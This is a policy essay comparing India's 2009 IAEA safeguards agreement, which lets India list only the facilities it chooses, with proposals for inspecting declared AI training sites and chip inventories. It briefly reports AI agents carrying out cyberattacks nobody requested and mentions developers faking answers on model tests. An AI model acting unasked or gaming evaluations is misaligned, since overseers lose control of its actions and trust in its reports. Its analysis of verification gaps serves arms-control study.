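# India's civil-military nuclear separation plan as a model for inspecting only declared AI training sites

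## India's separation plan and the problem of inspecting AI compute

India's Separation Plan, published in March 2006 with details added that May, stated which nuclear facilities the government would treat as civilian. A follow-up agreement that took effect in 2009 allows inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks on the peaceful use of nuclear technology, to enter the facilities that India chooses to list. The inspectors have no right to enter the others, including the publicly known plants that supply India's nuclear weapons, because India never agreed to open them.

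Checking limits on advanced artificial intelligence poses a similar problem. Companies train the largest AI models in data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, and armies and intelligence services also have uses for such data centres. A government that might let foreign inspectors into a commercial site would be far less willing to let them into a military one. It could instead offer the same bargain as India, opening the civilian sites it lists to inspection and keeping inspectors out of the rest. Whether anyone should accept that offer depends on how such a regime works in detail, and India's case provides a legal text and seventeen years of practice to examine.

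### One technology, two uses

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons use the same two materials, uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for a bomb, using the same kind of centrifuge for both. Enriching uranium to 4 per cent takes well over half of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade.

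Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms inside any uranium-fuelled reactor when an atom of uranium-238, the common isotope, captures a neutron and decays in two steps to plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor for a long time, as economical power generation requires, other plutonium isotopes build up and make the material harder to use in a weapon. An operator who wants weapons material therefore removes the fuel early. Workers at a reprocessing plant then dissolve the spent fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. The same plant can supply plutonium for new reactor fuel or for a bomb core.

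India's programme depended on plutonium from the start. The country has little good uranium and a great deal of thorium, so its planners laid out three stages in the 1950s. Heavy-water reactors would burn natural uranium and produce plutonium, fast breeder reactors would run on that plutonium and produce more fuel than they consumed, and later reactors would use the thorium. Reprocessing was therefore central to the plan for generating electricity. Operators of heavy-water reactors can also change the fuel while the reactor is running, which matters to weapons experts because the fuel can be removed early without a shutdown.

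The weapons work developed within this effort. In *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*, the text of the Separation Plan, India's Ministry of External Affairs described India as the only nuclear-armed state that had not begun with a dedicated military programme. It said the "strategic programme", the official term for the weapons work, was an offshoot of research on nuclear power and remained "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". The ministry had an interest in putting it this way, because the same paragraph concludes that India alone should decide what counts as civilian. But the history supports the basic claim, since one government department ran both the civilian and the weapons work, and the same research centre near Mumbai served both.

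### From the 1974 test to the 2009 agreement

India first tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion, but the supplier states were unpersuaded and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports. The Group later required any buyer other than a recognised weapon state to accept inspection of all its nuclear material, which India would not do. India also could not avoid the rule by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 as a weapon state, because that status is open only to countries that had tested before 1967.

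For three decades India therefore built its reactors largely alone and ran them on scarce domestic uranium. The isolation hurt electricity generation more than it hurt the weapons programme, because reactors need far more uranium than an arsenal does. India tested five more devices in May 1998. The sanctions that followed had little effect on the Indian economy, and the United States dropped them in 2001.

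On 18 July 2005, Indian Prime Minister Manmohan Singh and US President George W. Bush issued a joint statement. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law, and to work with allies so that India could buy reactors and fuel abroad. Singh promised to separate India's civilian and military facilities in phases, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA, and voluntarily place them under safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection measures the IAEA uses to check that nuclear items stay in peaceful use. The Separation Plan of March 2006 set out a list and a timetable for the separation.

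The US Congress passed an enabling law in December 2006. In India the deal nearly brought down the government because the communist parties that had kept Singh's coalition in office opposed it. Singh survived a confidence vote on 22 July 2008 by 275 to 256. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the inspection agreement on 1 August. On 6 September the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on full inspection, and in October India and the United States signed a cooperation agreement. India signed the inspection agreement with the IAEA on 2 February 2009. It entered into force on 11 May, and the Agency published it that month as INFCIRC/754, *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009).

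Specialists still disagree about the deal. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, welcomed it as bringing India closer to the non-proliferation regime. Critics said it left India too free to choose which facilities to open to inspection, and rewarded the country for decades of refusing to join the NPT. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the deal with. It was a gain over India continuing to build reactors without inspections, but a large concession relative to what the NPT requires of almost every other country.

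### Three kinds of safeguards agreement

The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in their territory or under their control anywhere. The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* describes the agency's task as verifying that none of this material goes into nuclear weapons or other explosive devices. The IAEA counted 181 states with such agreements in force in September 2022. Because the agreements cover all nuclear material, a state that leaves a plant out of its declarations commits a breach, which gives inspectors a reason to ask what else exists.

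The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have voluntary offer agreements. Each state offers some facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of these to safeguard. Large amounts of British plutonium are under safeguards through this arrangement. A state may withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of its agreement, and it need not offer anything connected with weapons.

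India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, have item-specific safeguards agreements, the oldest type, which predates the treaty. These agreements cover only the material, facilities and other items that the parties name, and they create no duty to declare anything else. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, describes them as a way for states outside the treaty to put civil facilities under safeguards.

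India's position looks most like that of the five recognised powers, since it too has weapons and chooses what to place under safeguards. On paper, its obligations for a listed facility are heavier than theirs. India said in the Separation Plan that it would keep its civilian facilities under safeguards "in perpetuity", whereas the five kept a right to withdraw material. It also gave up every military use of the listed items, including uses unrelated to bombs. A comprehensive agreement is looser in this respect, because it lets a state take material out of safeguards for something like a submarine reactor. The weakness of the Indian regime is how much it leaves outside safeguards.

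### What the 2009 agreement is for

Paragraph 3 gives the purpose of safeguards as to "guard against withdrawal of safeguarded nuclear material from civilian use at any time". This covers only the movement of material out of civilian use, and only material that is already under safeguards. It therefore excludes nuclear material that was never on the civilian side.

The rest of the opening section fits this reading. In paragraph 1, India undertakes that no item subject to the agreement will be used to make a nuclear weapon "or to further any other military purpose". In paragraph 2, the IAEA undertakes to apply safeguards to ensure this "as far as it is able". Paragraph 5 requires the IAEA not to interfere with India's use of material, equipment or technology that India has produced or acquired independently of the agreement for its own purposes. Paragraph 12 limits the agreement to the items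 defined in paragraph 11.

If India irradiated fuel in a listed reactor, separated the plutonium and sent it to a weapons laboratory, that would be a clear violation. It is called diversion, the movement of an inspected item or its product into a forbidden use. But if India made the same quantity of plutonium in an unlisted reactor, from its own uranium, and sent it to the same laboratory, it would break no promise to the IAEA, and the Agency would have no violation to report.

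This was deliberate. Three years before the agreement took effect, the Separation Plan already used the phrase about guarding against withdrawal to describe what the two sides would negotiate in Vienna. In the plan, India's Ministry of External Affairs also recorded that both governments had agreed the purpose "was not to constrain India's strategic programme" but to reopen civil nuclear trade. Judging the agreement by the size of India's arsenal therefore applies a test that the negotiators had ruled out. The IAEA could correctly find every year that all safeguarded material had stayed in peaceful use while the number of Indian warheads went up.

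### Why AI verification starts from compute

Writers on AI agreements mostly propose checking compute, meaning the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models and the processing those chips perform. A training cluster is a group of these chips networked closely enough to train one large model. Chips are physical objects that need buildings, power and cooling. Algorithms and datasets are harder to track because anyone can copy them at almost no cost and send them across a border in seconds.

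In their detailed July 2025 paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues considered only "large-scale" compute, by which they meant the work that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They chose this limit partly because frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models, is an industrial undertaking that costs billions of dollars and carries distinctive risks. They also reasoned that a lower threshold would push inspectors towards ordinary computers and require much finer measurement, and that alternatives to counting compute have their own problems, since electricity, for example, has so many other uses.

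They also argued that testing the AI products companies sell is not enough. Such tests miss systems that an owner runs privately, for instance for cyberattacks or internal research. A dishonest developer might recognise the tests and fake the answers. And a product's behaviour during a test gives an incomplete picture of how the developer trained it.

Baker and colleagues acknowledged that focusing on compute has drawbacks. A frontier model may not have to run at large scale to be dangerous. Verifying that a training run stayed within a limit on operations also does not establish that the resulting model is safe, so someone still has to show that the technical rule serves the policy aim.

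Within that scope they split verification into two parts. The first is to check the uses of compute that the owner has declared, by confirming that the training run produced the stated model from the stated data and that the model has the properties the rules require. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses. Inspectors have to account for everything that known data centres do, and they have to make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips under one owner's control, that could do the forbidden work instead. If all of these claims hold, it follows that the party under inspection has not used large-scale compute in breach of the rules.

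The logic fails if any one claim fails. A violator will pick the route where detection is least likely, so the whole regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If, for illustration, inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared work, 80 per cent of unreported work at known data centres and 10 per cent of work at hidden ones, a careful violator faces a 10 per cent risk of being caught, and raising the first figure to 99 would not change that. Baker and colleagues noted an exception to this rule of thumb, since a violator might spread small breaches over several routes and add them up.

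Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework. Their requirement for completeness resembles that of a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but India's agreement has no such requirement. No published proposal seems to have used the Indian arrangement as a model for AI compute, so anyone who draws the parallel has to argue it from the nuclear texts and the general writing on AI verification.

| Task for AI compute | Nuclear counterpart | Does the 2009 agreement attempt it? |
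|---|---|---|
| Check that declared uses follow the rules | Check that listed facilities and their material stay in peaceful use | Yes; this is its purpose |
| Account for all use of known data centres | Account for all material at every known facility | Only at the facilities that India lists |
| Find hidden data centres | Find undeclared plants and material | No |

India must give the IAEA a list of all the nuclear material at a listed facility, and the Agency keeps its own inventory, so the accounting there is meant to be complete. An AI equivalent would cover every chip-hour at an inspected data centre, including jobs the owner would prefer not to disclose. Other sites are publicly known but closed to inspectors. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, a known data centre with no accounting is a gap the verifier has to close, whereas the Indian framework allows known sites to be excluded.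 Work at an excluded site breaks no rule, so inspectors have no violation to detect, and "a low chance of detection" does not describe the situation well.

The agreement relevant to hidden sites is India's Additional Protocol, a supplement to its safeguards agreement. The model version widens the IAEA's reporting and access rights, but India's is much narrower. According to the IAEA, states with item-specific agreements may accept only the measures they choose.

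AI compute may also be harder to divide than India's reactors were. A cluster that trains a commercial chatbot this month can train a model for cyber operations next month, on the same chips and with no visible change to the site. The Indian government said in 2006 that its military programme was embedded in a larger, undifferentiated nuclear programme, and large data centres normally mix different kinds of work in the same way.

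Baker and colleagues described six "layers" of verification that could each provide a largely independent check: security features in the chips themselves, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power draw, protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They judged that a determined state could probably evade the technical layers until engineers did much more research and testing. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal group of conspirators.

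### The proposals of late 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) and that a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

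Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like that of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He called the embedded evaluators the key to making any such commitment verifiable, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Unlike an IAEA inspector in India, who works from a list of places, an evaluator with an employee's access can follow a project from team to team. But that access is limited to the company and doesn't cover a government's own clusters.

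In late November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve itself, so that people always remain involved, and would pace frontier development overall. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had voluntarily put off the initial training of its next model until at least January and adopted an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei said the wait could grow longer over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic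 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

Even a modest rule like the 14-day wait would require a verifier to have broad access to a company's computing. Logs from one cluster could establish the day training ended. But to check whether anyone used the model for research in the following two weeks, the verifier would have to examine every cluster the company can reach, because the finished model is a file that staff can copy elsewhere.

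In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explained that AI companies would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up. Such a ceiling applies to the most capable model anywhere, but inspectors confined to declared sites could report only on the most capable model at those sites. Altman and Brockman also noted that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, the same interest that would lead a government to keep some clusters off a list.

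Practical cooperation between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a global agreement, is at an early stage. In September, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Each government would decide what to report on the hotline, so a right to inspect would be a far bigger step. In an essay that month, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Beijing dismissed his plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The United States obtained India's promise of inspections in 2005 by offering to open the nuclear trade, whereas Amodei wants it to seek China's cooperation on AI safety while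 keeping the chip trade closed.

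## Deciding which sites go on the list

India alone drew up the list of sites that inspectors may enter, using criteria it published in the Separation Plan. For each facility, India's Ministry of External Affairs weighed the facility's nature, the activities in it, the importance of its materials to national security, and its location.

### The security test and the hub rule

The overarching criterion was a judgement about whether IAEA safeguards at a facility would harm India's national security, so even a plant that only generated electricity could be left off the civilian list. The ministry accordingly defined a civilian facility as one that India had "determined not to be relevant to its strategic programme", meaning that the weapons programme could do without it. The ministry also rejected a grid connection as evidence that a reactor was civilian, since the reactor would need one either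 way.

Two more rules narrowed the list. India would include only facilities that no longer did anything of strategic significance after the separation, so a plant had to give up any weapons-related work first. India would also leave out any facility in "a larger hub of strategic significance", even if the facility did no such work itself. The plan does not define a hub.

Apsara, a small research reactor at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Mumbai, illustrates the hub rule. India offered to move the reactor's French-supplied fuel core out of the centre and place it under safeguards elsewhere, rather than admit inspectors to the centre.

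Elsewhere India divided single sites into parts that were open to inspection and parts that were not. Varadarajan (2006), in *Nuclear separation plan*, reported the details that Prime Minister Singh gave Parliament that May. At the Nuclear Fuel Complex in Hyderabad, India offered six named plants, three of them in a part of the complex called Block A. At the Tarapur power station it offered units 1 and 2 but not units 3 and 4, so inspectors work at the same station as two reactors they have no right to enter. Since India accepted inspection of parts of a site where that suited it, excluding a whole hub was a policy choice.

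The ministry defended its selectiveness partly on grounds of cost. In 2006 India had 15 power reactors with a total capacity of about 3 gigawatts, while the United States had 104 with about 99 gigawatts. The ministry argued that a country with so few plants could not adopt solutions suited to much larger programmes. It wanted a separation that was affordable, did no harm to the three-stage programme, and was acceptable to Parliament and the public. The argument about size has some merit, because duplicating a reprocessing plant is expensive. But it doesn't explain why India alone should decide which plants are civilian.

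In December 2018 a member of India's upper house asked whether inspections would damage the country's nuclear security. The government answered "No, Sir" in the Department of Atomic Energy's *Nuclear Facilities under IAEA Safeguards* (2018). It could hardly have answered otherwise, because its criteria for choosing sites had already excluded any facility where it expected inspection to do damage.

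### How a facility joins the list

Under paragraph 14(a) of the 2009 agreement, India notifies the IAEA in writing that it has decided to offer a facility. The facility becomes subject to the agreement on the day the Agency receives the letter, and the Agency adds it to the Annex, the published list. Neither the Agency nor any other government votes on the choice. According to a note that accompanied the draft agreement in 2008, published by the Indian news site Rediff, India had requested this kind of "umbrella agreement", in which one legal text would cover whatever facilities India chose to notify over the years.

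India's first promise was to offer 14 thermal reactors, the ordinary kind of power reactor, for inspection between 2006 and 2014. It made the offer conditional on reciprocal steps by the United States and reserved the right to decide the phases. Varadarajan's report gives the planned years, and the IAEA's Annex gives the dates the letters arrived.

| Reactors | Planned year | Date the IAEA received India's letter |
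|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1 and 2, Rajasthan 1 and 2, Kudankulam 1 and 2 | 2006 | 16 October 2009 |
| Rajasthan 5 | 2007 | 19 October 2009 |
| Rajasthan 6 | 2008 | 19 October 2009 |
| Rajasthan 3 and 4 | 2010 | 9 March 2010 |
| Kakrapar 1 and 2 | 2012 | 3 December 2010 |
| Narora 1 and 2 | 2014 | 12 December 2014 |

The early delays occurred because the agreement took effect only in May 2009. Four of the reactors, Tarapur 1 and 2 and Rajasthan 1 and 2, were already under older safeguards arrangements in any case. From 2010 onwards India met every date for its reactors, which suggests that a government can keep to a list it writes itself. It listed the Kakrapar pair more than a year early and the Narora pair less than three weeks early.

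India promised to place "all future civilian thermal power reactors and civilian breeder reactors" under safeguards, but its government kept the sole right to determine which reactors were civilian. The promise therefore covers only the new reactors that India chooses to open to inspection.

India has several times used this discretion to open reactors to inspection. By August 2020 it had listed six reactors that were not among the original 14. Two of them, Kudankulam 3 and 4, are joint projects with Russia. The other four, Kakrapar 3 and 4 and Rajasthan 7 and 8, are Indian designs, and the plan allowed India to leave them off the list.

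Outsiders could not predict that choice. In *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism*, a paper published by Harvard's Belfer Center in May 2017, Ahmed expected these four Indian-designed reactors to add to the country's uninspected capacity. India listed the Kakrapar pair four months later and the Rajasthan pair in December 2019. Ahmed's expectation was reasonable at the time, because a new Indian reactor is outside the agreement until India notifies the International Atomic Energy Agency in writing.

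### Thirty-five civilian facilities

The March plan and the May details together list 35 civilian facilities. India never meant to open 12 of them to inspection. It described the nine research institutes as "safeguards-irrelevant" and described the three heavy-water plants in similar terms.

| Kind of facility | Named civilian in 2006 | Offered for inspection in 2006 | On the IAEA's list in August 2020 |
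|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Fuel plants at Hyderabad | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reprocessing plant at Tarapur | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spent-fuel stores | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Heavy-water plants | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Research institutes | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Facilities not named in the 2006 plan | – | – | 8 |
| Total | 35 | 23 | 29 |

Few people would object to leaving out the research institutes. One is a cancer hospital, the Tata Memorial Centre, and another is devoted to mathematics and theoretical physics. Leaving out the heavy-water plants is harder to defend. Heavy water contains no uranium or plutonium, but India's natural-uranium reactors, including those that make plutonium for weapons, can't run without it. The draft agreement published by Rediff also provided for safeguards on non-nuclear material and equipment, so India could have offered these plants.

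A state could lengthen its list of AI sites in the same way, by declaring dozens of university machine rooms with a few hundred chips each. This would hardly change the computing capacity open to inspectors. A useful declaration would list the sites inspectors may enter and the number of chips at each.

The IAEA keeps its own list, which has grown separately. In December 2018, India's Department of Atomic Energy counted 26 facilities under safeguards: 14 were operating reactors, 4 were reactors under construction, and the rest were fuel plants and material stores. Eight other operating reactors, four more under construction and "all other nuclear facilities" were not under safeguards. By August 2020 the IAEA's list had 29 entries. The IAEA published another addition on 13 January 2023, bringing the list to at least 30. It was the eleventh addition since the agreement took effect and the latest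 in the IAEA's index as of September 2025.

Only 21 of the 29 entries in August 2020 were in the 2006 plan. The other eight were the six newer reactors, a nuclear material store at Tarapur and a fuel plant at Kota in Rajasthan. The totals of 26 and 29 therefore don't mean that India has opened that many of its 35 civilian facilities. The entries also vary greatly in importance, since a storage building and a 1,000-megawatt reactor each count as one facility.

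Two facilities that India offered in 2006 were missing from the August 2020 list. One was the Tarapur reprocessing plant, which India had offered in "campaign mode", meaning that inspectors are present only while the plant processes inspected fuel. Ahmed's diagram of the Indian fuel cycle marks the plant as under these temporary safeguards, which probably explains why it has no permanent entry. The other was the spent-fuel store in Rajasthan, which India had promised to make available by 2009, so it was eleven years late.

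### Civilian but uninspected

Some of the facilities left off the list in India's 2006 plan are civilian. *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* (Robertson and Carlson, 2016) found that India's programme runs in three streams, "civilian safeguarded", "civilian unsafeguarded" and "military", and described the overlap between them as opaque. Some civilian facilities could add to India's uninspected stock of weapons-usable material even while operating under parts of the safeguards agreement, for instance through substitution, which releases material from inspection in exchange for other material.

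The eight power reactors that India left off the civilian list in 2006 show why two categories are too few. Two are at Kalpakkam, two at Tarapur and four at Kaiga. They generate electricity, and their omission does not prove that India uses them for weapons, but it does prevent outsiders from verifying that India doesn't. According to Ahmed, Anil Kakodkar, then head of the Department of Atomic Energy, said the fast breeder reactors had to stay off the list both for long-term energy security and to maintain a "minimum credible deterrent".

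Ahmed, a specialist on the Indian and Pakistani programmes, argued that Pakistan has to plan for every weapon India could make, including those made from uninspected civilian stocks. This assumes the worst case, and Ahmed allowed that India might use only its weapons-grade plutonium. But a rival has little other basis for planning when it can't tell an unused option from an active programme. Keeping power stations off the list therefore gives Pakistan a reason to build up its own stocks.

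Robertson and Carlson proposed that India place the most sensitive parts of its power industry under continuous safeguards and give up the options that let inspected items help produce uninspected material. They were mainly warning countries that sell India nuclear goods not to assume that the separation was complete. Governments reading a declaration of civilian AI sites could make the same mistake.

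### Ways to draw up an AI list

Suppose a state's AI chips, of various kinds, have the combined processing power of 1,000,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. This capacity, 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, is spread evenly across ten sites. The state declares seven sites, holding 700,000 H100-equivalents, and opens them to inspectors. It acknowledges the other three but keeps them closed. An intelligence service runs the first closed site. A cloud company runs the second on a campus it shares with the army. Another company runs the third, mostly for ordinary customers, but also has a defence contract.

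India's criteria would permit all three exclusions. The intelligence site does strategic work, the shared campus is a hub, and the government could judge that inspectors at the third site might learn something about the defence contract. The two company-run sites hold 200,000 of the 300,000 excluded H100-equivalents and may do civilian work most of the time. If a foreign government reasoned the way Ahmed expects Pakistan to, it would still count all 300,000 as potentially military.

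Letting the state choose which sites to list, as India does, is the easiest arrangement to negotiate because the state opens only the sites it is already willing to have inspected. But inspectors can't conclude anything from a site's absence from the list. If a satellite photographed a large data centre that wasn't on the list, the state could reply that it had never promised to list every site.

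A size threshold would remove that choice. If an agreement covered every site with more than 50,000 H100-equivalents, all ten would qualify. The owner of a 100,000-chip site might split it into three legally separate centres of about 33,000 chips each, joined by fast cables. The rule would therefore have to count nearby or closely networked chips under common control as one site. Inspectors would also need a way to determine how many chips are in a building they have not yet entered. A government with an intelligence cluster would almost certainly insist on an exception.

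The agreement could instead require the state to list everything and then claim exemptions. Inspectors would enter the same seven sites, but they would also know that three others were exempt and how much capacity the state had assigned to them. An eleventh site would then be evidence of a breach. Governments might object that the register would give an enemy a list of targets. They could reduce that risk by reporting the number and total capacity of exempt sites without their addresses, although outsiders would find the total harder to check.

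An agreement could also require the state to give a reason for each exemption, renew it every year, or keep exempt capacity below an agreed ceiling. India's plan contains no such conditions. Of the three approaches, listing every site and exempting some from inspection gives inspectors the most information for a given amount of access, and a state unwilling to admit inspectors to its military sites could still accept this approach.

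The owner of an AI site should have to list it before switching it on, because a company can start using a cluster as soon as it has installed the first chips. India began building Kakrapar 3 and 4 around 2010 and listed them in September 2017, but the delay did little harm because a reactor without fuel produces no plutonium. An eight-year phase-in like India's would be far too slow for AI. A state could train several generations of models on uninspected chips, then replace the hardware and open the building to inspectors while keeping the models.

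### Duties on sites and duties on developers

Governments can also attach obligations to companies, wherever their chips are located. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate developers of frontier models. California's law covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Some of its duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

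A single site in the ten-site state could pass that computing threshold in about a month. If each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, then 100,000 of them do 4 × 10¹⁹ per second and would reach 10²⁶ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A company could also split the work evenly between two sites. Rules that apply to the developer would still cover the whole run, but inspectors at one site would see only the part done there.

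Rules for developers don't cover an intelligence service that trains models with its own staff on its own chips. They also depend on knowing who the developer is, which is difficult when a customer rents computing time through a chain of shell companies. A site inspector can count the chips and ask for the job records, whoever the customer claims to be.

Reporting duties on developers and on sites would work better together. Each developer could name every site it used for a large training run, and each site could name every customer that used more than a set amount of compute. An auditor could then compare the two sets of records. If a developer reported using 60,000 chips for a month at a declared site and the site's records showed 20,000, the auditor would know to look for the rest of the work elsewhere. The comparison would miss work that a developer and a site both concealed.

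### Shared campuses and defence contracts

India's hub rule would be easy to abuse if an AI agreement copied it. Suppose the army rents space for 1,000 chips on a 100,000-chip commercial campus. If one strategic tenant makes the whole campus a hub, the 99,000 chips doing civilian work also become exempt from inspection. The ten-site state could lawfully exempt all seven of its declared campuses by putting a small military tenant on each.

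An agreement could instead follow India's practice at Hyderabad and Tarapur and define the inspected site as a hall, a building or a group of buildings, each with its own entrance, power supply and network connections. Inspectors could then visit everything except the army's 1,000 chips. Computers are harder to separate this way than reactors because staff can send a job from one hall to another through a cable, so inspectors would need to monitor those connections. Where physical division is impossible, the agreement could require the military tenant to move out within a fixed period. India proposed the reverse for Apsara, where the civilian material was to leave the strategic site.

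Defence contracts create a different problem because a cloud company may run military work on whichever chips are free. India's criteria require a listed facility to have stopped all strategic work, and the 2009 agreement bars the use of listed items for any military purpose. Under an equally strict AI rule, the company would have to refuse military work at its declared sites or build a separate site for it.

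Many companies would find it expensive to set aside separate chips for military work, and a government might prefer to exempt the whole cluster. The ministry made a similar argument in 2006, when it said that India's nuclear programme was too small to copy the solutions of larger ones. The argument is weaker for a state with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, because if its army needs 5,000, setting them aside would take up 0.5% of the total. An agreement could allow this without exempting an entire 100,000-chip cluster because of one military customer.

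A looser rule could permit ordinary military work, such as payroll or logistics, at a declared site and forbid only military training runs above a certain size. This would keep more sites open to inspection, but inspectors would have to check the size of each military job, and the army might not want to show them the records.

### Who declares a privately owned site

For decades the Indian government owned the nuclear plants and decided which ones to list. The atomic energy law allowed only central government bodies and government companies to hold licences. The SHANTI Act, which received presidential assent on 20 December 2025, replaced that law. According to PRS Legislative Research's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*, the government may now license Indian private companies, joint ventures between government entities and private companies,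 and anyone else it expressly permits. Companies incorporated abroad can't hold a licence directly.

Private licensees may build, own and operate reactors, but the state has kept control of the most sensitive work. In the Department of Atomic Energy's *Safeguards under SHANTI Act* (2026), a reply to a parliamentary question, the minister said that enrichment, spent fuel management and heavy-water production remained exclusively with the central government. Some enrichment may be open to private companies, however. World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process* lists enriching uranium, up to a level that the government will set, among the work they can do.

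Uranium mining also remains a state monopoly. The Takshashila Institution's *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (2026) suggested one possible reason, which is that the weapons programme needs domestic uranium because it comes without safeguards. If so, the government is opening power stations to private owners while keeping control of the uranium that foreign inspectors don't count.

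The minister also said that licence holders would be responsible for continuous monitoring, accounting and surveillance of their nuclear material. He didn't mention the IAEA. MP-IDSA's *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*, a brief from a defence research institute in New Delhi, describes accounting for fissile material as being under firm central control. Licence holders therefore appear to keep the records under government supervision. The government still decides whether to list a plant, because the 2009 agreement is between India and the IAEA and only India can send the letter. A private owner might want inspections to reassure a foreign supplier, but it could not put its own reactor on the list.

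The draft rules for the SHANTI Act, open for comment until 4 September 2026, would give the government a convenient time to decide whether a plant goes on the IAEA's list. ThePrint's *What do the SHANTI Act rules say?* (2026) describes a single licence that covers a plant from construction to decommissioning but requires the applicant to prove compliance at certain points before going further, such as before construction or before loading fuel. If the government decided at one of these points, foreign suppliers and neighbouring countries would know the status of each private reactor before it started up.

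Private companies own many of the largest clusters, so an AI agreement would have to deal with the division between owner and government from the start. The company knows how many chips are in the building and who uses them, but only the government can promise another state that inspectors may enter. If companies reported to their own government and it alone prepared the international list, officials could leave out a site without inspectors learning that the company had reported it. As a remedy, the agreement could require the government to either pass on each company's report or record an exemption for the site. Inspectors could then compare the number of reports with the number of listed and exempt sites.

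A company based in one country may own a cluster of AI chips in a second and rent it to a developer in a third, and each government could assume that another will declare it. The agreement should require the government of the country where the chips are to declare the cluster, because that government controls access to the building.

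## Inspecting a declared site

India's letter to the IAEA starts a set sequence of steps. India describes the facility and its nuclear material, the Agency reviews the design, the operator keeps records, the government sends reports based on those records, and inspectors visit to check. The agreement the IAEA published in 2009 sets the rules for each step, mostly in the form the Agency had used in India since 1969.

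Even with forty years of practice, the operators, the government and the Agency needed almost three years of intense preparation to change to the new agreement, as Ramakumar, a retired official of India's Department of Atomic Energy, recalled in *An Overview of Important Features of India’s Safeguards Agreement (INFCIRC/754)*. They had to set up new record systems, learn a new report format, send reports electronically and install remote monitoring at a store for nuclear material. An AI inspectorate would have no earlier practice to adapt.

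### Before the first visit

India has four weeks after listing a new facility to send the Agency the required list of nuclear material, with its composition, physical form and quantity. India also states the facility's type and capacity. The Agency sends India a copy of its own inventory every twelve months.

The Agency reviews the design only to satisfy itself that safeguards can work there. In a reactor, for example, inspectors need to know every route by which spent fuel could leave the building, so that they can watch or seal it. The review should happen as early as possible, and again before any significant modification. The Agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If India considers a drawing sensitive, it can insist that the Agency's staff read it on premises in India, and the drawing can stay there provided they can consult it again.

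The AI counterpart would be a site plan showing the racks of chips, the power supply and every cable that leaves the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposed something similar for checking that exported American chips stay where they should. Before a visit, the company would hand over a rack map, a list of chips by serial number, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who would accompany the inspectors.

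None of this needs new technology, and an operator could show sensitive plans in a reading room at the site, as India can. The early timing would matter more than it does for a reactor, because some of the monitoring methods described below work only if all data leaving the building passes through a few known points. Laying the cables that way during construction is much cheaper than rerouting them around 100,000 working chips. Operators also replace their chips every few years, so inspectors would regularly return to the plans under the rule about significant modifications.

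### Records, reports and the chip inventory

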